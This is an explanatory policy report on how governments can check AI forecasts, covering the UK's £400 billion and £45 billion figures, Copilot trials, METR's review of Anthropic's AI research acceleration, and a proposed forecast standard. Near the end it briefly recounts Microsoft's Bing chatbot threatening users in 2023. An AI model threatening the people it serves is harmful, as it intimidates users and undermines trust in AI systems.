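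By September the groups had received no reply. On the 10th the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) presents it as an inquiry into the appointment, while MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) describes a narrower request that the Commission answer the letter. By November the Ombudsman also had a case, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), on whether the appointment had followed conflict-of-interest rules.

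Snabe's advice could affect companies he has a stake in. More data centres could bring Bloom Energy more customers, and more AI in factories could help Siemens. But the EU was already planning to triple its data centre capacity before it appointed Snabe. An adviser with no shares might well recommend the same policies, so such advice would be weak evidence that his interests had influenced him.

The groups found Snabe's shareholdings in filings that American rules require company directors to make with the American securities regulator. Europeans could learn more about their envoy's investments from those filings than from the Commission's announcement.

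### Studies of corporate influence

Individual cases can't show how common corporate influence is. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map it more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technologies and "speculative studies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Researchers had already shared 25 of them in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories.

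The categories were also hard to apply consistently. Two people coded each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so the total of 249 depends on many judgement calls.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether any of these tactics changed a regulation. News that a company lobbied isn't proof that the lobbying worked. They also coded only corporate tactics, so they can't tell whether companies influence policy more than unions or campaign groups do. They name their own funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate.

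*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines 2,664 comments submitted on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It excludes mass mailings and comments under two pages. The researchers used language models to help extract and classify the sources that each comment cited.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. We would expect many more if companies were overwhelming regulators with favourable research. The table compares other commenters with businesses, for comments of the same length.

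| Commenter | Citations relative to a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with information. But trade associations often represent the same companies, and they cite more laws and government documents, so some of the industry's evidence may reach regulators under an association's name. Companies can also lobby and testify to Congress, which the study didn't cover.

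Tran and colleagues found that 40.3% of the research papers businesses cited came from universities and 15.6% were the businesses' own. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research.

Their method would also miss a commissioned report. It counts a source as a company's own only if one of the authors works there, so Public First's study would look independent if Google cited it. An earlier study of comments on American tobacco rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, did check for conflicts of interest and found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts and on work without peer review.

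Tran and colleagues don't know what effect the citations had on regulators. Many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule, and an agency that refers to a comment may not have followed its advice. They point to research on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### What readers can do with a funder's name

Disclosure is most useful when some researchers have ties to industry and others don't, but in AI it may often fail to distinguish between them. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. If nearly every expert has ties to disclose, a minister needs to know how large and how recent they are, and whether they concern the question at hand.

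Knowing who funded a forecast also isn't enough to work out how much to adjust it. If a government took a third off every sponsor-funded estimate, it would exactly correct an estimate that had been inflated by half, but it would make a careful consultant's estimate a third too low. Once sponsors knew about the rule, they would have a reason to inflate their figures.

Dismissing such forecasts altogether would also be a mistake. Von der Leyen's prediction for 2026 held up well even though it relied partly on people who sell AI, and BCG, which earns money from AI projects, produced one of the lower growth estimates.

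When Narayan named Google in Parliament, MPs gained a good reason to question the £400 billion figure, but they couldn't tell whether it was too high, or by how much.

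## Can anyone independent check the numbers?

An outsider can check whether the £400 billion estimate is too high by rerunning the forecaster's model with the same inputs, estimating the same quantity by another method, or waiting to see what happens. The British government's in-house figures and AI companies' statements about how fast their research is going need these checks as much as Google's estimate does.

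### What each check can catch

Rerunning a model finds arithmetic mistakes and shows which inputs matter most. But it keeps any bad assumptions, so a forecast can pass this check and still be badly wrong. Using a different method can expose a bad assumption, unless the second forecaster relies on it too. Comparing the forecast with what happens can reveal any kind of error, but usually after the government has spent the money.

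Public First didn't publish enough for anyone to rerun its model. The O*NET database is public, so an outsider could ask a newer language model to rate the same 17,000 tasks by the same rule. But that would be a new estimate, and if it came to £200 billion, nobody could tell which step had caused the difference from Public First's figure.

Others can estimate the gain another way, as the government in effect did when it arrived at £120 billion. Comparing the two forecasts shows how far apart they are, but not which is closer to the truth.

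Official statistics for 2030 will be of limited help in checking the forecast, because it is about the difference between the real economy and an imaginary one without AI, and nobody will ever observe that second economy. If output in 2030 is £2.9 trillion, a believer could say it would have been £2.5 trillion without AI, a sceptic could say £2.85 trillion, and the statistics would fit both claims.

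The inputs are easier to check. The government's medium scenario assumes that about 19% of firms will use AI in their core business by 2030, and a survey could show whether that happened. Public First published no adoption rate, so its readers can't check even this input.

### The government's own £45 billion

In January 2025 Peter Kyle announced that digital technology, including AI, could save the public sector £45 billion a year. No AI company produced this number, but ministers also stood to gain if people believed it, because they had promised better services on a tight budget.

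Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* explains where the figure came from, based on a note from a minister, Feryal Clark, to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit, did an internal analysis of central government, the NHS and the police, which officials then scaled up to the whole public sector. That is a big extrapolation, because a primary school has much less form-processing to automate than a benefits office.

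Clark's note gave three components: £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving them to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Clark called the £36 billion a conservative estimate and put the upper limit at £72 billion. The estimate is exactly half the upper limit, so it may simply have been calculated by dividing that limit by two.

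Outsiders can reconstruct a bit more. WireByte's *UK Gov Digital Savings Hype Criticized by MPs* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, gives the £45 billion as 4–7% of public spending, but a single sum can't be both 4% and 7% of the same total. The range makes sense if the 7% uses the £72 billion, which brings the sum of the components to £82 billion. £46 billion and £82 billion are 4% and 7% of roughly £1.15 trillion, close to total public spending in 2022–23. If this reconstruction is right, the £45 billion ministers quoted was the bottom of their own range.

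This kind of checking can't show whether the range itself is sensible. Clark also wrote that AI could reduce "current baseline spend" by 31%. The baseline is about £116 billion if the 31% corresponds to the £36 billion, or about £232 billion if it corresponds to the £72 billion. It is unclear from the published description which is correct.

At a hearing on 14 October 2025, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Onwurah said the technology department had told the committee that its method assumed 100% of routine tasks could be automated. Onwurah asked Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, whether he agreed. "I do not know what a routine task is," Davies replied, adding that he wasn't sure the government knew either.

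Davies also pointed out that "savings" could mean two different things. If the government wanted to spend £45 billion less, it would have to cut a lot of jobs or investment, because most public money goes on salaries and infrastructure. Getting £45 billion worth of better services for the same money seemed more achievable to him. But the government had counted savings and productivity gains together.

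Davies preferred the efficiency plans that departments had published with the 2025 Spending Review, which total £8–9 billion, about a fifth of the £45 billion. The plans are a useful comparison but not a proper second estimate, because the departments were setting targets for themselves, while the £45 billion is an estimate of long-term potential across the whole public sector, including councils. Davies also found the plans vague. The health department, for example, wanted to reduce staff sickness but did not say how.

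Waiting won't settle the question either, because there is no target date for the £45 billion in savings, which Clark expected "over the long term". Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess", and doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been saved.

The Treasury was more cautious about the number than Kyle. When an MP asked why the Spending Review didn't include it, the Treasury minister Darren Jones called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The number may still have influenced spending. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) says that estimates as high as £45 billion informed the review's promise of "a step change in investment in digital and AI".

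The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its conclusions in *Rewiring the state* (2026) on 3 June 2026. The committee found that the government had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms, despite spending £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Rewiring the state* (2026). WireByte reports that the MPs also called the £45 billion figure "minister-led hype" and thought such claims could undermine real improvements. The lack of a measurable plan is the more serious problem for anyone trying to check the forecast, because measurable steps would at least show whether the first few billion pounds had been achieved.

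Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. Her colleagues Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies reviewed research on AI and public-sector productivity. They found that studies rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology and that few researchers return after a pilot to see whether the benefits lasted. Parker complains that AI companies are too often "mark(et)ing their own homework". The £45 billion figure has several of the same weaknesses, although no company was behind it. Clark conceded in the note that the cost of the projects had yet to be worked out.

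The institute's own research with social workers shows why saved time is hard to value. AI transcription might give social workers more time with families, but some managers implied that they could use the saved time to increase caseloads instead. Larger caseloads could look like higher productivity until staff began to leave.

Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the institute wants more independent research and ranges instead of single headline numbers. The government had already promised some of this. According to Clark's note, officials were working with academics to strengthen the method and intended to publish peer-reviewed findings.

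### Two evaluations of Copilot

Trials can test one input to these forecasts, the time AI saves. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12, evaluated its own 1,000 licences separately and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

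| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000, about 70% of them for volunteers |
| Responses | 7,115 to a survey | Diaries from 32% of participants |
| Measure of time saved | Each person's estimate of their average daily saving | For each task in one week, time taken with Copilot and estimated time without it |
| Time lost | No option to report it | Counted if staff discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot |
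| Other evidence | Five focus groups | 19 interviews, and 11 people observed doing tasks |
| Result | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks, but no evidence of higher productivity |

The survey question explains part of the difference. Answers in the cross-government survey ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", so staff whom Copilot had slowed down couldn't report it. If half the staff saved 20 minutes a day and the other half lost 20, the true average saving would be zero. But the analysts used the midpoint of each range, so if everyone answered honestly, the half who lost time would count as saving 2.5 minutes each, and the calculated average saving would be about 11 minutes.

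The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counted time lost as well as time saved. If someone spent ten minutes getting Copilot to draft a briefing and then threw the draft away, the evaluation recorded a ten-minute loss. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot on average, while writing tasks produced the largest savings. Staff still had to guess how long each task would have taken without Copilot, so the department also watched six people do tasks with it and five without. Those groups are too small to support firm conclusions about the average worker.

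The trials also measured different things. A person can finish an email sooner without their team getting more done, and the department looked for evidence that teams did get more done. It interviewed six colleagues without Copilot, who hadn't noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. That is weak evidence that productivity didn't rise, because six people could easily miss a gain of a few percent, but it leaves little support for treating the 26 minutes as a measure of extra output.

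Staff liked Copilot in both evaluations. In the wider trial, 82% didn't want to go back to working without it, and at the business department, 72% were satisfied. But liking a tool doesn't mean it makes people more productive. In METR's experiment, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The Government Digital Service warned that readers should consider self-reported savings alongside other research. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* equated the result to 1,130 people gaining a full year, every year. That figure comes from multiplying the average saving by all 20,000 licence holders, although only 7,115 people answered the survey. Those who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the rest, since only 2% of them said they had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it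 in the previous 30 days. If only the active 80% saved time, the total falls to the equivalent of about 900 people.

The time saved in the trial is close to Google's figure, but the match is probably a coincidence, so it is weak support for that figure. Saving 26 minutes a day comes to about 97 hours over a year, and Public First thought generative AI could save the average British worker 100 hours. But the trial covered civil servants, who spend their days on documents and email, while Public First's figure is an average for all British workers, including nurses and bricklayers.

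The Department for Work and Pensions, which also took part in the trial, had a better design for isolating Copilot's effect. DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group of similar colleagues, and analysed the answers statistically. The comparison helps avoid crediting Copilot with changes that would have happened anyway, though people in both groups were still describing their own work.

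### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies' statements about their own research are harder to check than a survey of time savings because most of the evidence is secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far, and it led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and how employees used AI. As in its other work, METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore audited Anthropic's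 measurements without repeating them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where software or a marking scheme can grade the result. News reports tended to leave out these caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

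The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have accelerated more than its rivals, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper.

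If Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times the old one. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, the same share gives 1.24, and with 3 it gives 2.6. A government could reasonably treat 1.24 as a modest improvement in tools and 2.6 as an emergency.

Self-reports were even less reliable here than in the Copilot trial. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run.

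### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic said in a public risk report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

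The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own investigation, went further in November. She wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

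METR had been tougher on an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so the criticism is some evidence of METR's independence.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers go faster.

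That is a good reason, and a stronger one if METR is right about the speed. Publishing a recipe for accelerating AI research could make the danger worse. But a company could also use the same secrecy to hide something embarrassing, and readers have no way to tell which it is doing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful team might have reached a different number from the same data. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

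Outsiders can still test part of the result by looking for an acceleration in the benchmark scores of released models. Epoch AI has done this by fitting eight growth curves to the data, starting with a straight line for constant progress. It also varied how it counted releases, because a company that launches models more often can seem to be improving faster when it isn't. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument harder to defend, but they come only from Anthropic.

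No outsider can currently check the 80% attributed to AI, or METR's confidence that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Waiting will help more here than with the £400 billion. If Anthropic keeps going at 1.9 times its old pace, the models it releases over the next year should improve by almost as much as its models used to in two years. Anthropic could hold its best models back, and models already score nearly full marks on many of the benchmarks, but a return to the old trend would be visible within months.

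### What the British state can measure itself

The UK's safety institute (AISI) already runs its own hacking tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) sets out the plan for a much newer economic equivalent, a joint research body of the Treasury and the technology department modelled on AISI. It will track AI's effects and build scenarios that test forecasters' assumptions. In principle, it could do for the £400 billion figure what METR did for Anthropic's report.

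Much of its early data will come from companies. More than 20 large employers, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share information about how they use AI. Most of them buy AI and have no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits, though one of them, Accenture, sells advice on adopting it. LinkedIn will supply data on skills and hiring.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, the four companies that know most about how people use AI, have promised less. Their joint statement commits them to "share insights" about AI use, including by building on what they have already published, but it doesn't specify any dataset they must hand over. If they provide conclusions without the underlying records, the institute's economists will be in the same position as readers of METR's redacted report. The institute will publish only "selected analysis", so outsiders may not see all of its checks.

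The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is working on a different problem. The national accounts don't show how much of the economy AI makes up, because it is spread across categories such as software, research and cloud computing. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a plan to identify the relevant products and bring them together in one account. One difficulty is deciding what to count as part of the UK economy, for instance when a firm in Leeds pays an American company for a model running on servers in Ireland.

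This account should depend less on AI companies' goodwill, because the ONS can legally require businesses to answer many of its surveys. But it is still in development, its results aren't yet official statistics, and the ONS says it can't yet fully isolate AI's effect on the economy. Even a finished account would mostly show what Britain spends on AI and earns from it, not what the economy would have produced without it.

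Researchers could use tax and survey records to get closer to that missing comparison. They could track output per worker over several years at firms that adopt AI and at similar firms that don't, without asking an AI company for anything. So far the institute has agreed to explore with the ONS and the tax authority, HMRC, what data they could make available.

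## What should a government require before it relies on a forecast?

Britain already had rules that could have stopped ministers from repeating the £400 billion figure without naming Google. But most of them cover analysis that a department does or commissions, and those that cover a minister's speech carry no real penalty. A stricter standard could take most of its requirements from existing rules. The main additions would be a duty to name the funder and a practice of regularly scoring and correcting old forecasts.

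### British rules

The British civil service's main guide to checking analysis is *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, a network of analysts across departments. *The AQuA Book* requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of analysis. It also advises officials to log each assumption, with its effect on the result, how reliable it is, who made it and who approved it. Officials must either follow this advice or explain why they didn't.

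Such a log would settle most of the open questions about the £400 billion figure. But the department that commissions a study is responsible for these checks, and no department commissioned this one. When officials reuse existing work, the Government Analysis Function advises only that they may need to confirm that the method and assumptions suit the new purpose. A department therefore has a clearer duty to check a study it pays for than one a company offers it free, even though the free study is more likely to serve the company's interests.

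Departments must follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it to appraise regulations. Officials have to correct for optimism bias by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on past errors. For example, if a department's earlier digital projects delivered 80% of the benefits it forecast, it should cut the forecast benefits of the next one by about a fifth. Departments without such records can use the generic percentages in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*, but these are for costs and delays, not benefits.

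None of this would have reduced the £400 billion figure. Officials apply the correction to the proposal they are assessing, such as a training course. The UK government also tells them not to count changes in GDP or GVA when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to have a measurable effect on the whole economy. A growth forecast can still appear in the initial case for acting. Ministers could therefore use the £400 billion figure to argue for training workers, but not to choose 10 million places over 7.5 million.

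The correction also assumes that officials are always too hopeful. A department preparing for AI cyberattacks should correct for past errors in either direction, which may mean moving its dates earlier.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis* apply to speeches and press releases. Under these standards, public bodies should publish the analysis behind their claims, cite their sources, follow the advice of professional analysts, and avoid cherry-picking figures or overstating their certainty. *The Code of Practice for Statistics*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation, confirms that the standards apply to ministers and their advisers, and that they cover research and economic modelling as well as statistics. They therefore apply to a minister who quotes Public First.

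The standards don't mention funders, though, so a minister could name Public First, leave out Google and arguably comply. A minister who ignores the standards also risks little more than public criticism. The regulator can investigate how a public body uses a figure, but the standards aren't a core part of its decisions about accrediting official statistics, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Transition Guidance*.

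Many departments don't meet even the basic demand of naming the source of their figures. Civil Service World's *Statistics regulator calls for greater transparency in government comms* reports that the Office for Statistics Regulation examined a week of press releases from July 2025 and found that 17% named the source and just under 10% linked to it. The regulator's *Intelligent transparency* (2025) describes the exercise as illustrative and partly subjective. But even if the share naming a source were twice as high, most releases would still not name one.

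That November the authority's deputy chair wrote to ministers, including Peter Kyle, who had presented Clifford's plan to Parliament. *Transparency and a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics* (Young, 2025) asked them to commit their departments publicly to the standards and recommended that every figure in their communications link directly to its source. Four months later, Skills England repeated the £400 billion figure with no source.

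The UK government's *Ministerial Code* is weaker still, asking ministers only to be "mindful" of the statistics code, which it describes as good practice for official statistics. A consultancy's report for Google isn't an official statistic. The wording was still in force in August 2026, when the Royal Statistical Society quoted it in a letter to a senior minister. DSIT, the technology department, has promised to present data "free from political and commercial influences", but that promise is also about its official statistics.

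### American and international rules

American agencies have clearer duties when they pass on other people's work. The White House budget office issued guidelines in 2002, under the Information Quality Act, that make an agency responsible for the quality of an outside report if the agency distributes it in a way that suggests agreement. Qualified outsiders should be able to reproduce influential results, and people affected by an error can ask for a correction. In 2004 the budget office added peer review for influential scientific information, with tougher rules where the possible impact exceeds $500 million in a year. But the 2002 guidelines exempt press releases, where British officials most often repeated the £400 billion figure.

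The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump issued in May 2025, adds nine criteria for agencies' scientific work, including unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. According to the Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”*, the order's rules on using and communicating scientific data bind agency heads as well as their staff. The law firm Carlton Fields' summary, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, adds that the order covers contractors but not the non-scientific parts of a decision. Those parts would presumably include how much danger a government should accept.

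The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the EU's AI Act both set conflict-of-interest rules for people who assess evidence, but neither set of rules applies to a minister who quotes an outside report. The IPCC, which reviews climate science for the United Nations, requires its report authors to declare their interests, though they can still cite company-funded research. The AI Act creates a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI. Panel members must publish their interests and be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Snabe, the Commission's envoy, isn't on the panel and would presumably not qualify, because he chairs Siemens, which sells AI products.

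### A proposed standard

The standard below is a proposal. No government has adopted it, but most of its parts come from the rules above. Before relying on an AI forecast, a government would:

1. Name the original study and its funder wherever the number appears.
2. Publish the model, data and assumptions.
3. Give a range, and say which assumption moves it most.
4. Obtain a second estimate from someone without the same interest.
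5. Record the forecast in a form that others can score, and score it.
6. Set a review date, and correct every document that used the number if it turns out to be wrong.

Clifford needed only four more words, "in research for Google", to name the funder in the sentence that gave the figure. Publishing the model need not take much more space, since the government's own forecast fits into five lines of arithmetic.

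A range is much more useful if readers know what drives it. A minister who reads "£55–140 billion, depending mainly on how quickly firms adopt AI" knows to watch adoption, and would learn from an adoption survey within a year or two whether the country was heading for the top or the bottom of the range.

A government should look for a second forecaster who loses if the forecast is too high. Banks played that role for toll roads. The Office for Budget Responsibility could play it for AI, since its reputation depends on accurate forecasts. The second forecaster should also use a different method where possible. Somebody has to explain any large gap between the two estimates, which the British government still hasn't done for the two figures it has used.

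To correct a forecast, a government needs a list of every document that used the number. For the £400 billion figure, that list would include Clifford's plan, several announcements and a blog post, and an official could add a note to each in an afternoon. The notes matter because people tend to find a claim more believable the more often they see it, and few readers of a press release will see a written answer in Parliament.

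A government should require more of a forecast when the stakes are higher, as the Government Analysis Function already recommends for checks on analysis. A safety threshold here means a level of AI capability at which a government has decided in advance to act, for example by requiring tests before release.

| What the government wants to do | What it should have first |
|---|---|
| Quote the number in a speech or press release | The study and funder in the text, a range if one exists, and an official responsible for corrections |
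| Build a strategy on it | Also a published model, the most important assumption and a review date |
| Commit a budget | Also a second estimate, and a recorded forecast that someone will score |
| Set or relax a safety threshold | All six, with confidential review of dangerous details; temporary precautions can start sooner |

Ministers deciding on a safety threshold also have to weigh a forecast benefit against damage that nobody has priced. The Green Book's switching value, the value at which an option stops being worth it, is useful here. The invented safety rule from earlier gives up 5% of AI's benefit, and we can assume it cuts the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. If the benefit is £400 billion, the rule costs £20 billion and is worth it only if the accident would do more than £1 trillion of damage. If the benefit is £120 billion, the rule costs £6 billion and that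 switching value falls to £300 billion.

Ministers can judge whether an accident might cost more than £300 billion, even if they don't know what it would cost. A formal appraisal would have to value the delayed benefits directly instead of using a GVA forecast, but the calculation would be the same.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast unless it specifies an event, a date and a probability. With all three, a common measure is the Brier score:

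score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right gets 0, one who is certain and wrong gets 1, and anyone who says 50% gets 0.25. The table shows scores for two invented forecasters on four invented outcomes.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Happened? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
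|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of firms use AI in their core business | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Output per hour grows by 2% in a year | No | 90% | 0.81 | 70% | 0.49 |
| AI completes a 40-hour hacking task | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| AI runs a month-long software project | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.21 | | 0.19 |

Both forecasters expected all four events and were wrong about the same one. B scored better because A was more confident about the event that didn't happen. If it had happened, A would have won by 0.01 to 0.09. The only miss was an economic forecast, which is a reason to keep separate averages for impact and capability, since a forecaster can be good at one and poor at the other.

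The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). They can't change the second term, so they get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. This only works on forecasters who care about their score. A company might accept a bad score in 2030 in return for a favourable policy in 2026. To give forecasters a reason to care, a government would have to publish their scores and check them before quoting the same forecaster again.

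A forecast of one event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. When AI succeeded, the superforecasters received a terrible score of 0.95 and the experts received 0.84. But unlikely things do happen, and even a forecaster whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time in the long run has about a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten. A government needs dozens of questions, and it should put the same ones to every forecaster, because anyone can get a good score by choosing easy questions.

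Officials could score a forecast of one input to the £400 billion figure. For example, they might record a 50% chance that at least 19% of firms will use AI in their core business by the end of 2030. They can't score the £400 billion figure itself, because nobody will observe a British economy without AI.

### The £400 billion and a capability forecast

METR's forecast of when AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks is a good comparison because British officials already use METR's data. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is that AI will reach a 50% success rate on these tasks in mid-2029.

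| Requirement | £400 billion by 2030 | Month-long tasks by mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Study and funder named | Public First passes; the government failed until October 2026 | Passes |
| Model, data and assumptions published | Fails: key inputs are missing | Passes: outsiders have reanalysed the data |
| Range and main assumption | Fails | Passes: the faster recent trend gives a date as early as 2027 |
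| Second estimate | Partly: the government has one but hasn't explained the gap | Partly: AISI found a similar trend in hacking, but it uses the same kind of test and helps fund METR |
| Scorable | Fails: no probability or adoption rate | Partly: METR can't yet measure such long tasks reliably |
| Review and correction | Fails: the figure is still in old documents | Partly: METR updates its data, but governments that cite it needn't |

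Under the proposed standard, a minister could still mention the £400 billion forecast in a speech, but would have to add that Google paid for it and that it came without a range. The government couldn't base a strategy on it. The government's own £120 billion forecast would come closer to meeting the standard for a strategy, because officials have published its equations and a range. They would still have to identify its most important assumption and set a review date.

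METR's forecast does much better, but it is already out of date. The Government Office for Science put the longest software tasks that AI could complete at 12 hours in February 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would complete month-long tasks in spring 2028, more than a year earlier than Kwa and colleagues expected. At the 4.2-month pace that AISI calculated from METR's recent data, it would do so around June 2027. The 12-hour measurement is uncertain, but a safety plan that still used 2029 could be two years late despite citing a well-documented study. For capability forecasts, the review date may therefore matter more than anything else in the standard.

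### Objections to stricter rules

AI companies hold evidence that nobody else has, and a rule demanding publication could exclude it. Companies already choose what to reveal. Casper and colleagues note that after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. A government could let independent reviewers see sensitive material in confidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and publish who they were, what they couldn't see and whether their conclusion depended on secret evidence. A forecast reviewed this way deserves more weight than a company's bare assertion and less than a forecast that anybody can recompute. If the company refuses review, officials can treat its claim as a reason to investigate, but they shouldn't quote it as fact.

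AI can also change while a government is still checking a forecast. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold during a six-month review. But naming a funder takes minutes, and a rough second estimate might take a few days. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts who are short of time to check the riskiest parts first and state what they haven't checked. For a safety threshold, a government could choose its reviewers and arrange their access before it needs them. Officials had 21 months between Clifford's plan and Narayan's answer to check the £400 billion figure, so a lack of time doesn't explain what happened with it.

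The most serious danger is that strict rules could lead governments to discard true warnings. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger had a reassuring record of nine safe flights before it exploded in 1986. Von der Leyen's prediction about AI in 2026 would have failed almost every part of the proposed standard, yet it held up well.

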